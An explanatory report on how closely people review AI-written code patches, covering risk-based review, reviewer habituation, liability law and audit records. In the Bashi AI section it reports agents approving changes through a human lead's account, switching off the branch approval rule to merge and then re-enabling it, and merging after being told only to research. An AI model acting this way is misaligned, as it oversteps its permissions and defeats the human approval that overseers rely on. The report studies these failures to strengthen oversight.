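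Suppose that agents produce 1,000 patches a week and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer needs 20 minutes per patch and notices half of the wrong ones. Reviewing every patch takes 333 hours, about a full working week for eight people, and stops 10 wrong patches. If 60% of the wrong patches fall in the tenth that a risk score rates riskiest, reviewing only that tenth takes 33 hours and stops six. Reviewing the rest would take another 300 hours and stop four more, or one for every 75 hours.

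Auditing a random 5% of patches takes 17 hours and doesn't stop any wrong patches before release. In about 60% of weeks, the auditors would not notice any of the 20 wrong patches. Over several months, however, audits let a team estimate how many patches are wrong, including those that the risk score passed as safe. An audit therefore works better as a check on another arrangement than as a replacement for one. Scenarios stop only the wrong patches that make a scenario fail, and a team can't know in advance how many of the 20 will do so.

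### Reading only the risky changes

The risk score in this example resembles one at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which changes will cause failures in the live system. In the paper's example of how Meta tunes it, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause such failures.

Meta's review system, RADAR, uses this score to decide which changes can skip human review. Some AI-written changes come from standing instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. If Meta has put those instructions on a trusted list, the least risky half of their changes qualify. Other automated sources are limited to the least risky fifth, and engineers' own changes normally to the least risky 5%. A language model then reads each AI-written change and must rate its confidence that everything in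 it is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Meta also stops accepting changes from any instructions that have caused a failure in the past 60 days.

Meta's RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes without human review. Engineers reversed these a third as often as other changes, and they caused failures in the live system a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer failures than other changes even with human review. To measure the effect of skipping review, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

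### The case against reading everything

At Meta, the amount of code in each change roughly doubled in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer now submits about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites a company report that Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take 1,250 people working eight hours a day.

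Osmani (2026) concludes in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* that people can't realistically read all the code these systems produce. He recommends that people decide what the product is for, how the system fits together and what quality it must reach, and that they read code where automatic checks are weak or mistakes are costly. McCarthy goes further at StrongDM, where nobody reads any code.

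Reviewing the plan saves time and also lets a person correct a mistaken requirement before agents build on it, rather than discover it in the finished patch. Osmani compares reading a 200-line plan with searching 2,000 lines of generated code to find out what the agent decided. He would let a repair loop run unattended only if its check needs few resources, runs often and is hard to fake.

Reviewers may also catch fewer defects than managers assume. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to possible defects. The other comments can still be useful, for instance by making code easier to change, and a behavioural check would not replace them.

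People remain heavily involved even where AI writes most of the code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Steering can mean correcting an agent's instructions without reading its code, so the figure fits both Osmani's position and closer review.

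### The case for reading the code

Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM accepts that agents may write better code than people. The main risk it identifies is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to correct it. HumanLayer's engineers faced this problem after three months of not reading their code.

Osmani had a milder version of the same experience. An agent added a feature for marking favourites, the tests passed, and he tried it in a browser before merging it. A few days later he wanted to adjust what happened when a user tapped the icon, and found that he couldn't explain how the feature worked without going through it step by step. An approval step therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the code, including the person who approved it.

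The Stanford analysis also predicts a slower loss, in which confidence grows, people check less closely and engineers lose the skills they would need to catch a serious failure, but it gives no measurements. The engineers in HumanLayer's and Osmani's accounts could still read code. They had only lost track of what particular programs did, and they recovered that knowledge by studying the programs. An engineer who has lost the general ability to diagnose faults, or never learned it, would need much longer.

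Engineers who write requirements instead of reading code still need to know how to find faults. Someone who has never investigated a lost update between two servers is less likely to write a scenario that tests for one. A team could check whether its skills are fading by planting a fault in a test copy of its software every few months and timing how long an engineer takes to find it without an agent.

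### How closely people review AI patches

Many AI-written changes get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to public GitHub projects. It found that 61% had no recorded review and that people took part in reviewing only 16%.

People neglect human changes about as often. In projects that received both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human changes. Duma's team counted even remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so the share of changes that someone examined carefully is probably lower.

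Reviewers become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by agents over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for corrections halved. More experienced reviewers also wrote fewer comments on individual lines.

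The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality. They favour habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. They suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

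Reviewers sound more cautious when they describe their own behaviour. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human one. These are questionnaire answers, and Yu's reviewers may show how such intentions change after dozens of reviews.

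Neither study measures how often people approve a wrong patch. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) addresses this more directly with an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no detectable effect.

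This result is a problem for companies that send only risky patches to human reviewers. Risky patches are often complex, so the reviewers would spend their time on the code they are most likely to misjudge. Splitting a large repair into small ones before review may help more than adding a second reviewer.

A label did seem to matter in another experiment. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who chose between two patches for each of four real security flaws. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and AI the other. Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the information.

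People can distrust good patches. One participant in the experiment rejected a patch because an attacker could "probably" bypass it, although the researchers had tested and inspected every patch and considered all of them valid. Because the experiment included no patches known to be bad, it can't show whether people catch them.

A company can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding patches it knows are faulty to their queue and blocking those patches from release. Without this measurement, it can't tell whether requiring human approval for every patch stops half of the faulty ones, as in the example above, or hardly any.

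### Whether explanations and test results help

Participants in Iannone's experiment preferred patches with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. But an agent can also write a clear explanation for a wrong patch. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right, while sources helped them judge when to rely on it.

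Explanations can also lead people to accept fewer of an AI's recommendations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants trusted the AI most when it gave its fullest explanations, but they also rejected its recommendations more often than when its explanations were moderately detailed. The experiment was not designed to show whether those rejections were correct.

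Evidence that a reviewer can check seems more useful than a persuasive account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more with a problem, rather than just accepting the AI's answer, when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. It also cites a review of research that found explanations help only to the extent that they make checking possible.

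According to *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), developers don't fully trust repairs supported only by passing tests, and want to see what the program did when it ran. The paper presents a tool for comparing the program's behaviour under different patches. According to the paper's title, this saves a third of debugging time. For a leap-year patch, for example, a table of the program's old and new answers for 1800, 1900 and 2000 would show a reviewer more than a paragraph about century years.

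Starting from an AI-written review can narrow a reviewer's search. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 professional developers in which those given such a review concentrated on the places it pointed to and found no more high-severity problems than those working without one. The models used in the experiment are now old, but a stronger model could narrow people's search in the same way.

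Two engineers at Bashi AI, the startup that Manji studied, said their reviews were useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values, and that just reading the change added little. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic check had passed.

### Approvals that no person may have made

A company can require human approval for every change and still not know whether a person gave it. Bashi AI has a team of three that builds credit-analysis software. From 3 October 2026, GitHub let a change into the company's main code only after an account other than the author's had approved it. Excluding automatic updates to outside libraries, all 263 changes merged over the next two weeks met the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead.

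Manji made some of those decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which. GitHub showed 71 ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Engineers approved the other 192 changes, and one of the two engineers reported relying on review agents to read the code line by line, then checking the agents' findings before deciding.

Manji's account also let agents change the approval rule itself. In the weeks before 3 October, agents turned the rule off, merged changes and turned it back on. Written instructions gave little protection. One agent merged two changes after Manji had told it only to do research. The team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but software fully enforced only three of them.

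Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the rules. Teams have to deliberately configure GitHub to count only human approvals, because its own review agent has been able to submit approvals that count towards the requirement since September 2026. Reviewers also need to state their conditions in a form that the software can enforce. One Bashi engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first correct a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded plain approvals and both changes were merged without the correction.

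### Who is liable

If an unattended repair causes harm, the injured party needs to know whom to hold responsible. The Stanford analysis identifies three gaps:

- *Liability.* It is unclear whether responsibility falls on the engineers who designed the system, the provider of the model, or the company that sold the software.
- *Disclosure.* A seller can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it against simulated services. The customer can't judge this answer, because no standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score and no audit method covers such testing.
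- *Contracts.* Sellers disclaim liability for unread code in the same words they used when engineers had reviewed every line.

The analysis suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty tied to satisfaction scores. According to the same analysis, nobody has done so because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as a voluntary risk.

European law closes part of the liability gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that no person wrote or read the faulty code. It is also liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and it can't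 exclude this liability by contract. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

However, the directive entitles individuals to compensation, mainly for injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover a business's lost income. If a faulty repair to StrongDM's access software locked a corporate customer out for a day, the customer would still depend on its contract for compensation, which is what worries Stanford. The directive also exempts free open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

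The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then fix vulnerabilities without delay, test and review their products' security regularly, and keep technical documentation that includes how they handle vulnerabilities.

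None of these duties requires a person to read each patch, so unattended repair appears compatible with the Act if the manufacturer can document how it tests fixes. But the detailed documentation is for the authorities, so customers may still be unable to judge how a seller checks its code.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation standards require more than correct behaviour. DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, requires developers of the most critical programs to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also check the code against the requirements and account for any code that doesn't correspond to one. These checks would expose a special exception for the year 3172 in a leap-year function, which tests of ordinary years would miss. For many of the checks, the verifier must be someone other than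 the author, although a tool can do part of the work if the developers first demonstrate that it is reliable enough.

American rules for medical devices give regulators more scope to approve changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Such a plan might cover an agent that makes a narrow, well-defined kind of repair, but would not cover one that is free to rewrite anything.

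### What a record must contain

Liability rules and audits are of little use if nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. For example, an agent might repair a leap-year function that wrongly rejects 2000 and release the fix unattended. The table lists what an engineer would need to reconstruct that repair months later.

| Question | What to record | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong? | The input, the actual and expected outputs, and where the expectation came from | 2000 gave False; the documented calendar rule requires True |
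| What changed? | The exact versions before and after, the model, its instructions and any edited tests | One line of the function; no edited tests |
| Why this repair? | The diagnosis and the alternatives that the agent rejected | An exception for 2000 alone would fail for 2400 |
| What did the checks show? | Each check's result on both versions, with the time | The test for 2000 failed before and passed after |
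| Who or what allowed the release? | The person or rule, the agent session, and the approval settings then in force | A rule for small changes that don't touch stored data |
| What happened next? | The stages of release, the monitoring results, any altered data and how to undo the change | Full release after two hours; no data altered |

The record of who approved the release should come from a source the agent can't write to. Manji points out that a record the agent can create is not independent evidence of a person's decision. Check results should come directly from the software that ran the checks. One of Bashi's merge scripts read the wrong status and recorded four changes as passing, when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge.

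Teams also have to save some of this material before it disappears. Claude Code, the agent that Bashi used, deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, and GitHub's settings page shows only the current approval rules. An agent's explanation of its repair is worth keeping because code rarely shows why someone chose one solution over another, but the explanation can be wrong. The code versions and tests are stronger evidence, since an engineer can run the old code, see it fail, apply the patch and see it pass. A team can check whether its records are complete by asking someone who had no part in a repair to repeat those steps.
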